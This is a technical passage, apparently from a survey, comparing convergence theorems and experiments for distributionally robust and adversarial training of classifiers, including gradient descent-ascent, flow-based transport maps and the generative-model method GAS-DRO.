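The nested method solves a fresh search before every change to the classifier. Cheng and colleagues (2025) replace it with a single loop, known as gradient descent-ascent. Each round takes a batch B of m inputs x_i, moves each of their particles v_i one step by the particle-ascent rule given earlier, and updates the classifier by one descent step:

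$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,v_i).$$

Both updates use the values from the end of the previous round. The particles keep their positions between rounds instead of returning to their starting points, so they follow the classifier as it changes. A network can learn the map in the same loop by matching the particles.

The main convergence theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, at most l₀ per unit of distance, as the parameters and the input vary. The other is that every input has exactly one best destination, and that its score h satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

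$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_v h(v)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\left(\max_{v'}h(v')-h(v)\right)$$

for some μ > 0. A particle whose score is well below the maximum then always has a substantial gradient to follow, so it can't get stuck on a lower peak.

Under these assumptions, with suitable step sizes, some round among the first K has a gradient of V no longer than ε, where K is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2\,(l_0+1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{l_0+1/\gamma}{\mu}.$$

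Halving ε therefore quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. When γ is below the threshold 1/ρ, the second assumption holds automatically with μ = 1/γ − ρ, but the bound grows quickly as γ approaches the threshold. If l₀ and ρ are both 1, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases κ from 3 to 19 and the bound by a factor of about 28.

Above the threshold, μ has to come from an assumption about the classifier. Cheng and colleagues defend this assumption as a reasonable idealisation, since the penalty helps keep each particle near its starting point and makes the map less likely to send everything to one place. They also suggest that a condition on the average over inputs might be enough. The logistic example showed that even a very simple classifier can violate the condition as stated, so the theorem may not apply at the severities the single loop was designed for.

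Two further theorems reverse the order of play, so that the classifier responds to each distribution. They replace this condition on the particles with one on the classifier. The simpler theorem requires the loss averaged over the moved inputs to be strongly convex in θ throughout training. That is plausible for small regression models but not for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the loss, and a strongly convex function has only one minimum, so the two units would have to be identical at that minimum. The other theorem replaces the particle step with a proximal step and adds a term for the interaction between classifier and inputs. This term can supply some of the missing convexity, but the objection about swapped units still applies.

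### What a stationary point leaves open

A near-stationary point, where the gradient of V is nearly zero, might be the best classifier, a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

An extreme case is a network with all its weights set to zero, trained on ten equally common digits. It gives every digit a probability of 10% for every picture. Its loss doesn't depend on the picture, so the particles don't move. Because the digits are equally common, the gradient for every weight is also zero with the usual activation functions. This classifier therefore meets the theorem's conclusion with ε = 0, even though it is no better than guessing. Training from random weights is unlikely to end there, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

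V measures cross-entropy under one penalty, so minimizing it need not minimize the worst-case error, as the comparison with adversarial examples showed. The theorem also takes averages over P itself rather than a finite sample, so it doesn't cover how a classifier trained on 1,000 moved digits performs on new ones.

### A regression test with 200 points

Cheng and colleagues compared the two procedures on the regression problem described earlier, in which a model learns a known function from 200 points in a square. The nested procedure used BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, for its inner search. Both procedures used the same classifier step size and stopped when the gradients for the parameters and the particles fell below 0.00001.

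At γ = 0.5, the single loop needed 751 rounds, with one gradient evaluation per particle in each round. The nested method needed 752 rounds but 1,078 evaluations per particle, 44% more. Both reached the same solution. At γ = 1, the two methods again needed almost the same number of rounds (640 and 643), and the nested method again needed more evaluations.

Because the nested method started each search from the particle's previous position, its searches became shorter. The first ones took up to eight evaluations, but later ones averaged close to one, so by then the method was nearly single-loop.

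In another run at γ = 0.5, Cheng and colleagues halved the particle step size and doubled the classifier's, and the single loop converged in 373 rounds. If the stopping rule was the same, choosing better step sizes saved more work than removing the inner loop. The run at γ = 1 took 315 rounds, and the run at γ = 2 took 240. The points moved farther as γ increased, as the theory predicts.

These figures measure how much computation it takes to reach a solution, not whether the resulting model predicts better on shifted points than one trained in the ordinary way. That would be easy to check here because the correct value is known everywhere in the square.

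### Weaker assumptions about the classifier

Zhu and colleagues prove convergence for the outer loop under weaker assumptions about the loss. Their basic algorithm finds a distribution whose penalised score is within a set tolerance of the maximum, then takes one descent step on the classifier. For each input, the loss must change at a bounded rate as the parameters vary, and it must become convex in the parameters after adding a large enough multiple of their squared length. The loss need not be differentiable everywhere, and the theorem requires neither a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition nor an upper limit on γ.

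The worst-case value V can also have kinks. If a small change in θ makes the adversary switch an input from one destination to another, V follows one curve before the switch and a different one after it, and it has no ordinary gradient where they meet. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure progress by the gradient of a smoothed version,

$$V_{1/r}(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\left\{V(\theta')+\frac r2\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\right\},$$

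with r large enough to make the minimum unique. If this gradient is small, there is a near-stationary classifier close to θ.

This generality comes from assuming that the inner maximisation has succeeded. At large γ, we generally can't tell whether a program has reached the highest score or a lower peak. The JKO updates provably solve the inner problem only when γ is small.

| | How the inputs move | Main condition on the inputs | Main condition on the parameters |
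|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Full search each round | γ below 1/L | Smooth loss |
| Cheng and colleagues, main theorem | One step each round | One best destination and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition | Smooth loss |
| Zhu and colleagues, outer loop | Near-optimal solution each round | None beyond solving the inner problem | Bounded slope, limited downward curvature |

All three results are about reaching a near-stationary point. They don't show that training at large γ finds the worst distribution or the best classifier for a typical image network, so evidence of robustness in that setting has to come from experiments.

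### Attacks on robustly trained classifiers

Sinha and colleagues compared their method on MNIST with ordinary training and three kinds of pointwise adversarial training, including one that used projected gradient descent (PGD). They set the pointwise limit equal to the radius their own method reached, so the adversaries could change the images by comparable amounts. Every network classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under PGD attacks, all the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one, and the network trained by their method did best, even when the attack limited the largest pixel change instead of the Euclidean distance.

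They also lowered the penalty for altering a test digit until each network misclassified it. For the network trained with their method, the altered digit usually looked like the class the network chose. This is a good sign, because the network tends to misclassify a digit only when the picture has really changed. It also means that some of a robust classifier's apparent errors at large perturbation budgets may be correct answers to pictures that no longer match their labels.

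The advantage shrank when Sinha and colleagues trained and tested with larger attack budgets, and against large attacks their method did worse than pointwise training designed for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. The attacks also took only 15 steps, a modest test by later standards.

Xu and colleagues focus on that weakness. In their version of the game, they train a flow for several steps, update the classifier once on the moved inputs, and repeat. They compared their classifiers with those of Sinha and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including two-class versions with randomly selected classes, under PGD attacks with Euclidean and maximum-norm limits. The flow-trained classifiers had slightly lower error under small attacks, except in one of the two-class CIFAR-10 tests, and a much greater advantage under large attacks.

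The dividing line was an attack size of about 0.2 times the average size of an image. Under the maximum norm, most images have a size close to 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so an attack of 0.2 can change every pixel value by about 51/255. That is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. A large black-and-white digit may still be readable after such a change, but a small photograph can become hard to recognise. The clearest gains on CIFAR-10 therefore occur where the original labels are least reliable.

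This comparison omits pointwise training against PGD. Sinha and colleagues had already found that PGD training did better than their method against large attacks, so outperforming their method in that range does not show that the flow outperforms PGD training, the standard defence. Testing a defence with PGD alone is also weak evidence, because PGD depends on useful gradients, which may have been missing in the VGG-16 experiment. Attacking both classifiers with AutoAttack would help rule that out.

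In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 features, by contrast, classifiers trained against a neural map alone were less robust than those trained against direct searches. The two results may be compatible. A 15-step search can stop well short of a distant peak, which would favour the flow at large budgets, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave their direct searches many more steps per round than their map. On this reading, robustness depends more on how well the program solves the inner problem than on whether it uses a map. This is a conjecture, because neither experiment varied the quality of the search alone.

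Cheng and colleagues provide no evidence on whether training against the generated distribution makes image classifiers more robust. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report gradients, the matching loss and examples of moved images, but they don't compare the classifier's robust accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier. The falling gradients show that the training loop is settling, but they would also fall if it were settling on a classifier no more robust than the original.

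### Changes that no attacker chose

Many users care more about ordinary changes in conditions than about attacks. There is some evidence from outside image classification that this kind of training helps with such changes. Sinha and colleagues trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the simulated next position, then tested it with different physics. The table shows the average number of steps before failure, out of a maximum of 400.

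| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Nobody designed these changes to exploit the controller, so the gains don't come from testing with the same attack used in training. Robust training also didn't reduce performance in the original environment. But the task is small and the controller was a lookup table, so the experiment is weak evidence about neural networks.

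### How standard adversarial training compares

Standard adversarial training is the same game with an adversary that perturbs each input separately, usually by PGD. Robustness on CIFAR-10 is commonly measured by accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The leading networks that Bai and colleagues examined in 2023 averaged 57.7% on this measure. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74%, after studying how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. They also found that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because some of the attacks make the original label wrong.

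Transport-map training has no comparable score. Xu and colleagues tested with PGD, Zhu and colleagues attacked feature vectors rather than pictures, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy. The data also differ greatly in scale, since Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 of the 50,000 available CIFAR-10 pictures for their min-max training.

Training against a worst-case distribution should also help more against distributional attacks than against AutoAttack. Le and colleagues found that networks trained against pointwise attacks lost much more accuracy when the attack could move some inputs further than others, and distributional training is a natural way to try to close that gap. Testing this would require training two networks of the same size on the same data, one against each kind of attack, and evaluating each network under both.

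### Replacing the Wasserstein limit with a generative model

Wen and Yang doubt that a Wasserstein limit is the right target for training. They object that the search is difficult, that the usual approximations allow unrealistic distributions, and that guarding against these distributions makes the trained model too cautious.

Their alternative, GAS-DRO, searches over the parameters ω of a generative model such as a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder. If P_ω is the distribution the model produces, the adversary solves

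$$\max_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\omega}[\ell(\theta,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\omega,P)\le\epsilon,$$

where J is the generative model's reconstruction loss on ordinary data. A multiplier turns the limit into a penalty and rises whenever J exceeds ε. For diffusion models, Wen and Yang borrow a method from reinforcement learning, proximal policy optimisation, which makes high-loss samples more likely while restricting how much the model changes in one update. The program then draws a set of adverse samples, trains the predictor on them and repeats.

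One experiment forecasts emissions from electricity generation. The training data come from California in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets are from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. A second experiment trains a digit classifier on 4,096 MNIST images and tests it on MNIST and on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, with and without added noise or missing patches. The table gives the average squared error over the 14 forecasting sets, the average accuracy over eight digit sets, and the accuracy on unaltered USPS digits.

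| Training method | Forecast error | Digit accuracy, average | Unaltered USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Extra training data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 66.2% | 63.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler limit | 0.0288 | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| Wasserstein limit on inputs | 0.0342 | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Wasserstein limit on codes (DRAGEN) | 0.0230 | 68.3% | 64.1% |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 71.5% | 71.8% |

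GAS-DRO has the best result in every column, though on unaltered MNIST digits it scores only slightly higher than the Wasserstein method (85.7% versus 85.6%). The Wasserstein method also improves on ordinary training in every column. This is modest but direct evidence that training against a nearby worst case can help when handwriting comes from a new source.

In the forecasting test, however, simply adding samples from a diffusion model reduced the error more than the Wasserstein adversary did. Part of GAS-DRO's gain in that test may come from having a good generator, so comparing it only with ordinary training would overstate the adversary's contribution. The digit classifier was also very small, with eight hidden units and images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

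The training times and memory use only partly support the complaint about Wasserstein methods. In the forecasting test, the Wasserstein baseline took 2,896 seconds to train, compared with 1,897 for GAS-DRO with a diffusion model and 494 with an autoencoder. But the diffusion version used about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the Wasserstein baseline used about 0.4.

Transport maps can still be defended, because Wen and Yang tested neither FlowDRO nor the map of Cheng and colleagues. Their Wasserstein baseline is the 2017 method of Staib and Jegelka, which moves the inputs directly. The closest method in the table is DRAGEN, which limits Wasserstein distance between autoencoder codes and came second in both averages. This suggests that much of the baseline's weakness comes from measuring distance between raw inputs, though not all of it, since GAS-DRO still led DRAGEN by 3.3 percentage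 points on digits with the same autoencoder.

Replacing the limit with a penalty does not by itself justify the criticism that approximations admit unrealistic distributions, because an exact solution of the penalised problem is the worst case among all distributions no farther than it is from the original. If the result looks unrealistic, the cause may be the choice of γ, the way distance between inputs is measured, or the quality of the search.

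GAS-DRO's formal limit does not ensure that generated samples are realistic, though the generative model's training and architecture may keep them so in practice. Wen and Yang prove that a low reconstruction loss bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to P_ω, but that direction of the divergence mainly penalises a generator for failing to cover real data. If a generator draws 90% of its samples from P and 10% from meaningless noise, the divergence is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, however strange the noise is. A Wasserstein limit would also restrict how far that 10% could move from the real data.

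The fairest comparison would give both adversaries the same autoencoder, predictor and computing time. One would move codes with a learned map, and the other would adjust the decoder. People could then check the labels of samples from each adversary, and the trained classifiers could be tested on the same new handwriting and against the same attacks.
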